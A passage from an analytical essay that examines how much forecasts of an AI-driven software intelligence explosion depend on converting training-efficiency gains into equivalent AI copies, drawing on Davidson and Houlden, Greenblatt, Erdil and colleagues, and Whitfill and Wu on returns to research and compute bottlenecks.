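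If each token is no more productive than before, research labour grows as the cost reduction to the power 0.7 + 0.3/3, or 0.8. Multiplying 0.8 by 1.25 gives exactly 1, so doubling training efficiency doubles research labour. Greenblatt says the round number is a coincidence. He raises the exponent to about 1.1 to allow for a company that puts some effort into speed and better tokens.

These figures are much lower than Davidson and Houlden's 2, partly because they use a different unit. Under a parallel penalty of 0.7, doubling employees' speed is worth 1/0.7, or about 1.4, doublings of the number of copies. Greenblatt's 1 and 1.1 therefore correspond to a *k* of about 1.4 and 1.6, close to the 1.7 from toy experiments. The estimates still don't agree on the source of the improvement, since Greenblatt's comes almost entirely from running models more cheaply and quickly, and Davidson and Houlden's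 almost entirely from better models.

Greenblatt later moved towards Davidson's figure. Replying to a commenter called deep, who had reworked his calculation, he said that labour probably grows with about the square of training efficiency. He cited Davidson's comment as his reason, so the change adds no new evidence. It may also mix units. Davidson's two doublings are of parallel labour, and they equal only 1.4 doublings in Greenblatt's unit of faster employees. For labour to grow with the square of training efficiency in that unit, *k* would have to be about 2.9.

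### A million-fold gain, taken apart

Greenblatt's 2025 essay allows a better test because it describes what a large software gain would deliver. He guesses that once AI has automated AI research, software progress equivalent to a tenfold increase in effective compute would bring three times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed and a 20-fold improvement in rank among human professionals. Moving from the 1,000th best software engineer to the 100th best is a tenfold improvement. For an AI that is already the best, he counts another tenfold improvement as a gain equal to moving from 10th to 1st.

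Greenblatt considers this one plausible way to divide up the gain, but warns that the whole exercise is speculative. This division gives a larger total gain than the square-root rule, under which a tenfold gain in training efficiency allows either 3.2 times as many copies or a better model. Getting nearly the full gain in both copies and capability is possible only if many advances reduce running costs without helping to raise capability.

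Six such steps make a million-fold gain. Over those steps, the number of copies grows by a factor of about 1,000, speed grows by a factor of about 4, and rank improves by about eight orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden cite these figures to show what rapid software progress might mean. A company could go from 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, to 30 million far more capable AIs, each thinking 120 times as fast as a person.

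If *k* is 2, a million-fold gain in training efficiency is equivalent to having 10^12 times as many copies. Greenblatt's extra copies account for a factor of 10^3, and fourfold speed, converted with λ at 0.6, accounts for a factor of about 10. Greater capability has to account for the remaining factor of about 10^8. Neither Greenblatt nor Davidson and Houlden give the 10^8 figure, which is calculated here from their numbers.

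The hundred million copies' worth of capability is spread over eight factors of ten in rank, so each tenfold improvement in rank has to be worth about a tenfold increase in copies. Davidson and Houlden assume that the median technical employee at a leading AI company is about the 1,000th best in the world. The best researcher would then be worth 1,000 median ones. Because of the parallel penalty and the need for experiments, 1,000 times as many researchers would speed up progress only about eightfold. So *k* = 2 implies that a company staffed entirely by researchers as good as the best would progress about eight times as fast as one staffed entirely by median researchers.

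When a reader questioned whether capability could be expressed in copies at all, Davidson compared his assumptions with a number of this kind. His median values imply that ten times the effective training compute speeds up research fourfold (100^0.3). He then estimated the same speedup from Greenblatt's figures for rank and a survey of researchers at AI companies conducted for the *AI 2027* forecast, and got only 2.2. He called the difference "a fairly big discrepancy" and said he might have given too much weight to capability.

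The 2.2 can be reconstructed from the survey's estimate that replacing an all-median staff with an all-top staff gives a 6.25-fold gain. At Greenblatt's rate of 20-fold in rank for each tenfold gain in effective compute, a 1,000-fold improvement in rank takes about 2.3 tenfold gains, and each of these must multiply the benefit by 2.2 to reach 6.25. Davidson first got 1.5 because he mistakenly used the survey's figure of 2.5 for replacing a company's actual staff, which already includes some top researchers, and another commenter spotted the error. Doubling effective training compute is worth slightly more than doubling the number of copies at 2.2, but would have been worth less at 1.5, which Davidson thought seemed wrong.

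Even the corrected figure leaves something out, as Davidson noticed. Greenblatt's 20-fold improvement in rank comes on top of three times as many copies and 1.25 times the speed. On Davidson and Houlden's exponents, the copies raise the pace by a factor of 1.39 and the speed by 1.12. Multiplying both by 2.2 gives about 3.4, not far below 4, and *k* comes out at 1.8. For the million-fold gain, the two calculations compare like this:

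| Part of the gain | Greenblatt's figure | Equivalent copies if *k* is 2 | Equivalent copies using the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| More copies | About 1,000 times | 10^3 | 10^3 |
| Faster thinking | About 4 times | 10^1 | 10^1 |
| Greater capability | About 10^8 in rank | 10^8 | 10^7 |
| Total | | 10^12 | 10^11 |

So most of the discrepancy disappears once the comparison covers the whole gain. But *k* still depends on λ. If λ is 0.4, the same survey gives a *k* of about 2.4, because each extra copy adds less, so it takes more of them to match a better researcher. The effect of a tenfold gain on the pace of research falls only slightly, from 3.4 to 3.1. Taking *k* from one source and λ from another can therefore produce a pair of values that neither source supports.

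### How much capability does compute buy?

The survey calculation uses Greenblatt's figure for how much rank improves with effective compute, so it can't confirm that figure. He thinks standard deviations describe progress beyond the human range better than ranks do, and estimates that each tenfold gain in effective compute adds about 1.2 standard deviations, with "huge error bars".

His main evidence is the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which he takes to be worth a 10- to 30-fold increase in effective compute. GPT-4 outscored GPT-3.5 by 1.2 standard deviations on the LSAT, the American law school admission test, by 0.5 on the SAT and by 1.9 on a calculus exam. OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview, o1 and o3 each improved by about one standard deviation on competitive programming problems and on a mathematics contest, and OpenAI said o3 used ten times as much compute as o1. Both comparisons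 suggest an improvement of about one standard deviation per tenfold gain.

Estimates based on brains and board games are higher. People whose brains are 12% larger score about 0.3 standard deviations higher on IQ tests, and a tenfold increase in size is about 20 successive increases of 12%, which would add up to six standard deviations. Greenblatt halves this estimate if a brain's training data should grow with its size, as a language model's does. The reviewer of Davidson's earlier report knew of no evidence that this holds between one human and another. Greenblatt also points out that age and genes could affect both brain size and intelligence, which would make the estimate too high. For AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, he gets two to four standard deviations, or perhaps one if the program isn't allowed to search ahead while it plays.

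These differences change *k* substantially. Greenblatt places the best few researchers at a company about three standard deviations above its median employee. Using that figure, the survey's 6.25-fold gain and the same allowances for copies and speed, *k* is about 1.5 if each tenfold gain adds one standard deviation, about 1.7 if it adds Greenblatt's own estimate of 1.2, and about 3.3 if it adds three. The lower values are based on the only evidence from language models, which consists of exam and contest results. A model that rises one standard deviation among people taking a law school test may not rise as far among people who choose which experiments to run.

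## How much do forecasts depend on this conversion?

The forecast in Davidson and Houlden's Forethought paper starts from returns measured in training efficiency and ends with doublings of equivalent copies. The conversion factor *k* therefore affects three of its inputs: whether progress accelerates after full automation, how fast software has been improving, and how much improvement is still possible.

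### The measurement behind the forecast

The starting figure comes from computer vision. Erdil and colleagues estimated the returns to research, *r*, at about 1.4, using training efficiency as the output of research and the number of authors publishing in the field as the input. Their 90% interval runs from 0.8 to 2.4, so even before any conversion, returns could be above or below 1.

When input and output both grow exponentially, *r* is the growth rate of the output divided by that of the input. Training efficiency in the vision data doubled about every 9 months, so an *r* of 1.4 corresponds to the number of authors doubling about every 13 months.

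The interval is wide because there were few data points. For fields like this, Erdil and colleagues start with deliberately vague assumptions about the parameters and use the observations to narrow them. This method gives an answer even when there are fewer data points than parameters, but much of the initial vagueness remains in the answer.

Davidson and Houlden chose computer vision because they consider it the best evidence available. Estimates for other kinds of software range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5. Preliminary work on language models suggested a figure somewhat higher than 1.4, but Davidson and Houlden thought it too speculative to use. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, uses the same research more directly. Its default of 1.25 comes from Erdil and colleagues' results across several domains, and the model allows for roughly tenfold uncertainty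 in the parameter it derives from that figure.

### From 1.4 to 1.2

Davidson and Houlden make five adjustments to their initial *r* of 1.4. The first is to multiply it by *k*, which they set at 2, raising *r* to 2.8.

They then raise it to 4, using a multiplier of 1.45 that they chose by judgement. They do this because the vision data cover only the main training run, and developers also improve models afterwards through fine-tuning, scaffolding and prompting. In their view, these methods could make AIs think much faster, but might also run into steeply diminishing returns while the underlying model stays the same.

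The remaining adjustments lower *r*. In Davidson and Houlden's scenario, the stock of hardware stops growing, so the number of experiments that can be run each year stops rising, which brings *r* down to 3. They keep the cut small because they think the most important experiments are about as large as the training run of a leading model. Growing compute hasn't let developers run more experiments of that size, since the leading models grew too. A forecaster who thinks compute limits research more severely would make a larger cut.

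Fixed hardware also removes a source of easy discoveries, because each increase in scale has let researchers look for previously unexplored algorithms that work only at that scale. To estimate how much this contributed, Davidson and Houlden replace the 9-month doubling time with OpenAI's 16 months for image classifiers, which was measured at a fixed level of performance. Multiplying 3 by 9/16 gives 1.7. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't exact. The hardware needed for a fixed level of performance shrinks over time, so progress on fixed hardware might be slightly faster.

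Finally, returns may worsen before full automation arrives. Davidson and Houlden estimate that software is about ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten) from its limits, and assume that *r* falls by the same amount with each one until it reaches zero. They expect three orders of magnitude of progress by 2030, which would lower *r* by 30%, to 1.2.

If *k* is left open instead of being set at 2, every later figure becomes a multiple of it:

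| After adjusting for | *r* if *k* is 2 | *r* for any *k* |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (computer vision estimate) | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Value of better models | 2.8 | 1.4*k* |
| Improvements after the main training run | 4 | 2.0*k* |
| Fixed computation for experiments | 3 | 1.5*k* |
| Fixed scale of hardware | 1.7 | 0.84*k* |
| Returns that worsen over time | 1.2 | 0.59*k* |

The right-hand column is calculated from Davidson and Houlden's figures, but they don't report it. The final *r* is about 0.6 times *k*, so it reaches 1 when *k* is about 1.7, the value they took from toy machine learning experiments. Progress accelerates in their median forecast only because they also gave some weight to the higher figure from studies of human productivity.

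The next table extends the arithmetic. Davidson and Houlden treat *r* as uncertain by a factor of three in either direction, and the third column applies that range to each new median. The last column comes from running their equations once for each *k*, with everything else at its median (an eightfold initial speed-up, a *p* of 0.3 and a ceiling on training efficiency 11 orders of magnitude above the starting level). It measures progress in years at the recent pace of overall AI progress, including hardware.

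| Conversion factor *k* | Final *r* | Chance that *r* starts above 1 | Years of AI progress in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a doubling of training efficiency is worth a doubling of copies) | 0.6 | 26% | About 2 |
| 1.7 (toy experiments) | 1.0 | 50% | About 3 |
| 2 (Davidson and Houlden's choice) | 1.2 | 58% | About 4 |
| 2.5 (human productivity) | 1.5 | 68% | About 6 |

The forecast does not change sharply at the threshold. When *k* is 1, each doubling of software takes at least 15% longer than the one before, yet AI still makes two years of progress in the first year, because full automation initially makes software progress eight times faster. If that speed-up stayed constant, the year would bring eight years of software progress, or four years of overall AI progress, since Davidson and Houlden credit software with half of recent AI progress. The value of *k* matters more for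 what follows the initial jump, and most for the extreme outcomes.

### Leaving out the value of better models

Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the capability adjustment is speculative, so they check it by estimating *r* from runtime efficiency alone. They start again from 1.4 and lower it to about 1, because a gain in training efficiency may bring a smaller gain in runtime efficiency. They then allow for techniques that improve only runtime efficiency, such as distillation, quantisation and sending easy tasks to smaller models. This gives an *r* of about 1 to 2, which they call broadly consistent with their main estimate of 1.2. They conclude that *r* is fairly likely to exceed 1 even without any gain in capability.

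But the check leaves out all three downward adjustments from the main estimate. Whether researchers are making models cheaper or better, a fixed stock of hardware would worsen returns by limiting experiments and leaving no new scales to explore. Together the three adjustments multiply *r* by about 0.3, which would lower the check's range from 1–2 to about 0.3–0.6. The main chain gives the same range when *k* is between 0.5 and 1. *k* would be 1 if better models had no value beyond their running costs.

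So the efficiency-only estimate doesn't show that the main result is robust to the conversion. Under consistent assumptions, progress slows after full automation unless better models are worth much more than cheaper ones.

### Six months or three

The conversion also sets the assumed pace of recent progress. Davidson and Houlden start from an estimate that training efficiency doubles every 8 or 9 months, which they shorten to 6 months to include improvements made after the main training run. Dividing 6 months by a *k* of 2 gives their 3-month doubling time for software. With a *k* of 1.7 it would be about 3.5 months, and with a *k* of 1 it would be 6.

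The figure of 6 months is uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that the training needed to match GPT-2's prediction error fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, which means efficiency doubled about every 9 months. For the whole process of developing a model, it cites an estimate of 3.5-fold a year, or a doubling every 6.6 months, which is close to Davidson and Houlden's figure. It also cites an estimate of tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

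An error in *k* partly cancels out when the forecast is expressed in years, but an error in *r* does not. At the assumed pace, six years of software progress is 12 doublings of training efficiency. That is 24 doublings of equivalent copies if *k* is 2 and 12 if *k* is 1, but it is the same improvement and counts as six years either way.

### How far away is the ceiling?

Davidson and Houlden estimate the room left for improvement by comparing AI training with human learning. They put a person's lifetime of learning at about 10^24 operations and assume, as a "very toy calculation", that the first AI to fully automate research takes 10^28 operations to train. Matching human learning would then improve training efficiency by four orders of magnitude, or between two and six given the uncertainty.

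Davidson and Houlden think AI could go well beyond human learning. The brain gets far too little data for its size by the standards of language models, and correcting this alone might bring a 10- to 100,000-fold gain. People also spend much of their time learning things irrelevant to their work, and brain cells communicate slowly. Such factors add up to 4 to 14 orders of magnitude, which Davidson and Houlden cut to between 4 and 10 because some of the gains may overlap. This brings the total distance to the ceiling to 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. The largest documented gain they cite is two orders of magnitude over three years.

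All of these are gains in training efficiency, while each step of the simulation is a doubling of equivalent copies. Davidson and Houlden convert orders of magnitude into years at one a year, because effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, and then convert years into doublings at four a year. Their median of 11 orders of magnitude becomes 44 doublings. But those are doublings of effective compute, so the conversion leaves out *k*. Eleven orders of magnitude are about 37 doublings of training efficiency, which equal about 73 doublings of equivalent copies if *k* is 2.

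Taken literally, the stated conversion puts the ceiling too close. With 44 doublings left instead of 73, the median run above makes about three years of progress in its first year instead of four. But the published results suggest that the simulation works differently. Ten years of AI progress is 20 years of software progress. At four doublings a year, that takes 80 doublings, and even the most distant ceiling would allow only 64. Yet 18% of the simulated runs make ten years of progress within one year. Either the simulation contains a conversion that the paper doesn't describe, or its ceiling and its results are in different units.

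### The headline forecast

Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with parameters drawn at random from their ranges. In 57% of runs, software alone delivered at least three years of AI progress within one year, and in 41% it did so within four months. They round these results to one significant figure and summarise them as a roughly 60% chance of three years of progress in one year and a 20% chance of ten years of progress in the same time.

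Davidson and Houlden also ran a variant that simulates a gradual approach to full automation and starts earlier, so it uses a median *r* of 1.7 instead of 1.2 and moves the ceiling three orders of magnitude further away. The chance of three years of progress in one year rises only from 56% to 59%, but the chance of ten years nearly doubles, from 17% to 32%. Several things differ between the two versions, but Davidson and Houlden attribute the more dramatic outcomes to the higher *r* and the more distant ceiling. A higher *k* raises *r* in the same way, so their warnings of very rapid progress depend on the conversion much more than the 60% figure does.

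They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say its exact numbers are "obviously not to be trusted". Some simplifications make the forecast too cautious, especially the assumption that hardware stops growing. Others make it too aggressive, because AI systems that fall short of full automation may already have made the easier discoveries.

One caveat about *k* is that the value they give to better models assumes each doubling of effective compute will keep improving capability as much as it has in the past. They consider this arguably optimistic, since developers may now have to use a lot of compute to produce good data. It could also be pessimistic if researchers find architectures that gain more from scale.

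### Can anyone measure *r* better?

Even if *k* were more precise, the number it is multiplied by would still be unreliable. Counting authors leaves out the growing amount of computation they use for experiments, as well as ideas from neighbouring fields. Erdil and colleagues describe both problems and see no easy solution. They also point out that researchers can define the input narrowly or broadly. For computer chess, it could be the people working on the leading programs or everyone working on game-playing programs. Narrow groups often grow faster because they start small. If training efficiency doubles every 9 months, *r* is 1 with a count that also doubles every 9 months, and 2 with a broader count that doubles every 18 months.

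A longer record doesn't necessarily help. Erdil and colleagues fitted the same law to US productivity from 1948 to 2014, with far more data than exist for any kind of AI. They couldn't rule out, at the usual significance level, that the number of researchers had no effect. Researchers and productivity also rose so closely together that the 67 years of data were equivalent to only about three independent observations for separating the parallel penalty λ from β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If researchers do matter, the data still give a usable estimate of *r*, the ratio of the two. But they provide little information about λ, and the number of copies that faster thinking is worth depends on λ.

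More recent data allow a rough alternative to the computer vision estimate. Cunningham and colleagues define research input broadly as researchers, computation for experiments and computation for running AI researchers, each weighted by its share of spending. They cite estimates that staff at the leading companies has grown two- to threefold a year, that the total stock of chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year, and that salaries made up around a third of the cost of developing models. They found no data on the computation used to run AI researchers. If salaries are a third of research spending and chips are the rest, research input has grown about threefold a year. The returns are then about 1 if training efficiency has also grown threefold a year, and about 2 if it has grown tenfold, the highest estimate they cite.

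These returns are calculated from the collected figures and can't simply replace the 1.4 in Davidson and Houlden's chain. The input includes computation, so more AI labour on fixed hardware would increase only about a third of it. For progress to accelerate, *k* would have to exceed 3 in the first case and about 1.4 in the second. Disagreement about how fast training efficiency is improving therefore changes the threshold about as much as the whole dispute over what a better model is worth.

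Cunningham and colleagues propose measuring how much a more capable model adds to research, rather than expressing better models as copies. They say this effect depends on "the returns to intelligence", which nobody understands well. Their condition for acceleration multiplies the returns to research by two other quantities: how much research effort rises when models become more capable, and how much more capable models become when training becomes more efficient. Together, these two quantities take the place of *k*.

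They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On their calibration, acceleration requires each additional point on the index to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate from speed-ups reported by AI engineers that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, though they see signs that it is rising. This estimate can't confirm or refute a *k* of 2, because it describes research in which people still do much of the work, while Davidson and Houlden's figure is meant for a time when people do none.

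AI companies already have much of the missing information. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how much compute they used to train models after 2024, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems, and how many of their staff are researchers or engineers.

Critics of the existing estimates have also proposed controlled experiments. A company could give research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much each team improves an algorithm, which would show how strongly progress depends on experiments. Researchers could retrain models with old and new algorithms on old and new data to measure how much of the past improvement came from data. They could also test whether methods discovered in small training runs still help in large ones. These experiments would improve estimates of *r* but not of *k*. Testing a method at the scale of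 a leading model also takes as much compute as training one, which few organisations can afford.

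## When can better models be counted as more models at all?

Estimating the conversion factor *k* makes sense only if *k* is a single number. By using a value of 2, Davidson and Houlden assume that each copy of a better model is worth the same number of copies of the old one, whether a company runs a thousand copies or a million. This is true only if research depends on model quality in a particular way, and it may not, even when AI does all the work.

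### Quality as a multiplier

Let *V*(*n*, *q*) be the pace of research when *n* copies of quality *q* do it. Suppose that everything else stays fixed and that more copies always help at least a little. A rise in quality from *q*₀ to *q*₁ is worth *m* times as many copies if

*V*(*n*, *q*₁) = *V*(*m* × *n*, *q*₀)

In general, *m* depends on *n*. It is the same at every *n* exactly when the pace depends on a single product,

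*V*(*n*, *q*) = *F*(*n* × *g*(*q*))

where *g*(*q*) is the amount of labour that one copy of quality *q* supplies. The proof takes one line in each direction:

1. If the formula holds, the two paces are equal when *n* × *g*(*q*₁) = *m* × *n* × *g*(*q*₀), so *m* = *g*(*q*₁)/*g*(*q*₀), which doesn't contain *n*.
2. If the multiple is the same at every *n*, let *g*(*q*) be the multiple for a rise from *q*₀ to *q*. Then *V*(*n*, *q*) = *V*(*n* × *g*(*q*), *q*₀), which depends only on *n* × *g*(*q*).

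*F* can be any increasing function, so diminishing returns to extra copies don't by themselves violate the condition. The condition fails when a better model helps in some way that extra copies can't.

Economists who construct price indexes met this condition long before AI. If a shop replaces half-pound packets of butter with one-pound packets, a statistician can count one new packet as two old ones. In the simple version of this approach, one unit of the improved good does what some fixed number of old units did. *At What Price?* (2002), a National Research Council review of the US consumer price index, calls the approach "repackaging" and traces it at least to the economists Franklin Fisher and Karl Shell. In *Price Indexes*, Shell describes their work, first published in 1968, as extending cost-of-living theory to changes in taste and quality.

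The National Research Council also imagines petrol that takes every vehicle 25% further per gallon and is otherwise unchanged. One new gallon is worth 1.25 old ones, and a driver who used to pay 5 cents a mile now pays 4. The example works because the fuel helps every vehicle equally, just as a fixed *m* requires quality to help equally at every number of copies. The Council struggles to think of real cases that fit exactly, apart from changes in package size.

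Growth economists make the same assumption about people when they count labour in efficiency units, so that a worker who is twice as productive counts as two workers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that Davidson and Houlden adapted a law of research from Jones that treats researchers this way. Only the total number of units matters, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one.

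It still makes sense to measure a model's quality by its effect on research when the model is counted as research labour. Economists once disagreed about whether a better computer should count as more computer because it does more for its owner or because it takes more resources to build. Triplett (1982), in *Concepts of Quality in Input and Output Price Measures*, argued that both sides were right, because inputs should be measured by usefulness and outputs by production cost. AI software is both, because research produces it and then uses it as labour. Eth and Davidson's unit values it by usefulness in both roles, so the unit is better suited to measuring the research workforce than the product of research. If an easy discovery happens to make models far more useful, it counts as many doublings for little effort, and the forecaster will conclude that software is easy to improve.

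### Ideas that no crowd finds

Tadepalli objects to efficiency units, which assume that researchers differ only in how many units of labour they supply. If that were true, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli considers this implausible, and the same objection applies to replacing a strong model with many copies of a weak one.

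Suppose a strong model has a 10% chance of finding a certain idea in a month, a weak model has a 0.01% chance, and copies search independently. About 1,050 weak copies then have the same chance as one strong copy, and the ratio is the same for teams of any size, so the unit still works when success is rare. But the objection succeeds if the weak model's chance is zero, perhaps because it can't follow the necessary argument, since no number of copies is then enough. The National Research Council describes the same limit for products with entirely new characteristics, such as the first mobile phones, for which it says repackaging can't help.

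Finding a good idea also includes recognising that it is good. The 1,050 weak copies will produce many more proposals than the strong one, most of them bad. If the copies can't tell which proposals are good, the company has to test them, and the extra copies don't supply the computation for those tests.

The objection is weaker after full automation than the example suggests. Full automation means that AIs can do every task in AI research, so even the weaker model in the comparison is a competent researcher, not a student. Much progress in the field has also come from many modest improvements, which a large team can find. And a weaker workforce could build a stronger model that then finds the difficult idea. This last reply is more useful for forecasting than for defending the unit, because the unit compares the pace of research now, before anyone has built the stronger model.

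Whether better models can be counted as more models therefore depends on the size of the gain. A model and its immediate successor probably differ mainly in how often they succeed, so the improvement can be expressed as a finite number of copies of the older model. That is much less likely for a million-fold gain in training efficiency. Tadepalli models capability as the share of research tasks that AI can perform and assumes that people always do the rest, so the formal results concern partial automation and don't settle the question.

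### Crowding

The parallel penalty raises a different difficulty. If the pace of research rises as the number of copies to the power *p*, matching a *G*-fold rise in pace takes *G*^(1/*p*) times as many copies. The number of equivalent copies can therefore be enormous when the effect on research is modest. Davidson and Houlden take 0.3 as their median for *p* and let it range from 0.15 to 0.6:

| *p* | Copies worth as much as a doubling of pace | Copies worth as much as a tenfold rise in pace |
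|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3.2 times as many | 46 times as many |
| 0.3 | 10 times as many | About 2,200 times as many |
| 0.15 | About 100 times as many | About 4.6 million times as many |

Errors grow in the same way. A company that overestimates a gain in pace by 10% will overestimate the equivalent number of copies by 37% if *p* is 0.3, and by 89% if *p* is 0.15.

None of this violates the condition, since a constant power of *n* × *g*(*q*) is one of the permitted forms of *F*. But a constant exponent is only a convenient way to describe crowding. Suppose that 10,000 research questions are open, that each AI picks one at random, and that two AIs on the same question achieve no more than one. If the company runs 1,000 AIs, they rarely pick the same question, and doubling the model's speed achieves as much as running 2.1 times as many copies of the old model. If it runs 5,000, doubling the speed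 achieves as much as running 3.1 times as many.

With 7,000 AIs, about half the questions already have an AI working on them. Extra copies could at most cover the other half, which would not quite double the pace. Even a model that only does the same work in half the time would double it, so no number of extra copies of the slower model is equivalent to the faster one.

### When experiments are scarce

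Computation for experiments can impose a similar ceiling. How soon the ceiling matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour can replace that computation. If the elasticity is 1 or more, enough labour can raise the pace of research without limit. If it is below 1, the pace approaches a maximum, however much labour is added.

The next table uses the standard formula for a constant elasticity. It gives labour and computation equal weight at the start, holds computation fixed and leaves out the parallel penalty. Each entry is the factor by which the number of copies must grow to double the pace again.

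| Rise in pace | Elasticity of 1 | Elasticity of 0.83 | Elasticity of 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 2 | 4 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| From 2 to 4 | 4 | 6.1 | 22 |
| From 4 to 8 | 4 | 11 | Impossible |
| From 8 to 16 | 4 | 46 | Impossible |
| From 16 to 32 | 4 | Impossible | Impossible |

If better models only supply more labour, they can be counted as extra copies of an old model, even when there is a ceiling on how much extra labour can speed up research. A model that does the work of two old ones still counts as two, even if that work adds little to progress. The count can fail when a better model also gets more out of each experiment, for instance by choosing a more informative one. Near the ceiling, this can speed up research when extra copies would add almost nothing, so the number of old copies needed to match the better model grows without limit.

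Davidson and Houlden's model sets the elasticity at exactly 1. Epoch AI had argued for a lower figure, noting that the elasticity between labour and capital in US manufacturing is about 0.7. It said that at this value, software progress without extra hardware would stall after less than a tenfold gain in efficiency. In his reply, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson calculated that the manufacturing figure would limit AI software progress to about six times its present speed, however many AIs worked on it and however clever they were. He puts estimates from across the economy at roughly 0.45 to 0.87, which imply maximum speeds of 2 to 100 times the present one.

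Davidson thinks most of these limits are implausibly low, because unlimited researchers could run smaller experiments, stop failures early and optimise every part of the system. His best guess is an elasticity between 0.83 and 1, which implies a maximum speed at least about 30 times the present one. He bases this on his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers, and he accepts that a sceptic could still hold that the maximum is low.

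Davidson has stronger doubts about using the economic estimates at all. The estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two, whereas AI labour could grow by several orders of magnitude. They also describe the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, and Davidson cites Charles Jones's suggestion that people eventually invent methods of production that make good use of whichever input is abundant. AIs that think quickly might reorganise research within days or weeks.

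In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity in AI research itself, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their method assumes that each company buys the cheapest mix of staff and computation that produces a given amount of research. Computation became much cheaper relative to staff over the period, so they could estimate how well one replaces the other from how far companies shifted towards computation.

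The result was 2.58, which makes the two good substitutes. But leading models also grew, and useful experiments may have to grow with them. Whitfill and Wu therefore estimated a second version in which research needs experiments close in size to the training of a leading model. Those experiments became more expensive relative to staff, and the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

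The two results imply different conditions for explosive progress in their model. If the elasticity is above 1, the parallel penalty λ must exceed β, the exponent for how much harder improvements become to find. If it is below 1, improvements must become easier to find as software gets better, which they consider fairly implausible. Sampling error doesn't account for the difference between the estimates. With the larger of their two standard errors, the 95% interval for the first estimate stays above 1, and the interval for the second ends at about 0.7, the manufacturing figure.

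The second estimate is less reliable than the first. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute. They took a press report that OpenAI's research compute in 2024 cost a third as much as its training compute, and applied that ratio to every company and year. The number of frontier experiments, the input whose scarcity they want to measure, is therefore constant in their data. Once they control for training compute, only differences in headcount determine the elasticity. The first estimate avoids this problem, but Whitfill and Wu point out that if it were correct, controlling for training compute shouldn't have changed the answer. Both estimates treat all researchers as equally good, so neither can show how having better researchers compares with having more of them.

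Later work hasn't resolved the disagreement. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. It also reports estimates by Ho and Whitfill that put the returns to research, *r*, between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI.

These returns would not last long if labour and computation were even mildly hard to substitute for each other. Suppose they matter equally at full automation, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.83, the lower end of Davidson's range. As AI labour grows and computation stays fixed, further labour matters less, so *r* falls. It drops below 1 once AI labour has grown about fivefold if *r* starts at 1.2, or about 170-fold if *r* starts at 1.9.

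These figures come from combining the sources' numbers, and they make the early stages look less secure than Davidson suggests. He expects the difference between 0.83 and 1 to matter little until labour has grown by several orders of magnitude. By his formula, a thousandfold increase in labour would speed up progress 32-fold at an elasticity of 1, but only tenfold at 0.83. He is quite uncertain, giving a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware.

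### Cheaper experiments

Davidson also argues that research needs experiments, and computation is only a means of running them. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Both inputs to research, labour and experiments, then grow on fixed hardware, and the ceiling rises with the workforce. If the number of experiments the hardware could run grew at exactly the same rate as AI labour, progress would accelerate even with an elasticity near zero, provided λ exceeded β.

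But Eth and Davidson's unit doesn't make clear how to count such a gain. Suppose one discovery lets a company run twice as many copies of its AIs and also halves the cost of every experiment. With Davidson and Houlden's median exponents, the extra copies speed up research by 23% and the extra experiments by another 23%, or 52% together. The same speedup from copies alone would take four times as many copies. A forecaster who counts copies would therefore record one doubling, while one who compares the pace of research would record two.

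Neither count fits Davidson and Houlden's model, in which better software adds labour but not experiments. If the forecaster records the discovery as two doublings, the model has four times as much AI labour although the company has only twice as much, and if the forecaster records one, the model leaves out the extra experiments. A separate variable for experiments would solve the problem, but the forecaster would then need two numbers for software instead of one. Cunningham and colleagues do this in their model, which separates data, experimental computation, and the computation that runs AI researchers.

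The benefit of running experiments with less computation depends on how large the experiments have to be. Whitfill and Wu note that better algorithms make research computation go further but raise the effective size of the leading model by the same proportion, so the number of experiments a company can run at that model's scale stays the same. Davidson responds that researchers may be able to learn from experiments that use ever smaller fractions of a company's computation. He also notes that over the past ten years, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI computation, so the world can run significantly fewer near-frontier experiments. If progress depended on the number of such experiments, he argues, it should have slowed down.

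The historical argument is good evidence against a strict limit, but weaker evidence against a partial one. The number of researchers rose over the same period, which may have made up for some of the lost experiments. Learning from small experiments is also uncertain, since some algorithmic improvements appear to help only in large training runs.

Whitfill and Wu's model includes a factor for how far researchers can extrapolate from small training runs to large ones. If a company can learn what it needs from runs a thousandth the size of the one that trained its leading model, it can do a thousand times as many useful experiments as it could at full size. They treat this factor as fixed, which assumes that AIs extrapolate no better than people do. An AI that extrapolated better would be a better researcher, but their model would count the improvement as more experiments rather than more labour.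 So capability gains can have the same problem as efficiency gains.

### One step at a time

A forecaster can avoid much of this by converting only small improvements. Eth and Davidson's definition suits this approach because it compares an improvement with more copies of the AI a company already has, not copies of some original model. The improved AI then becomes the reference for the next comparison.

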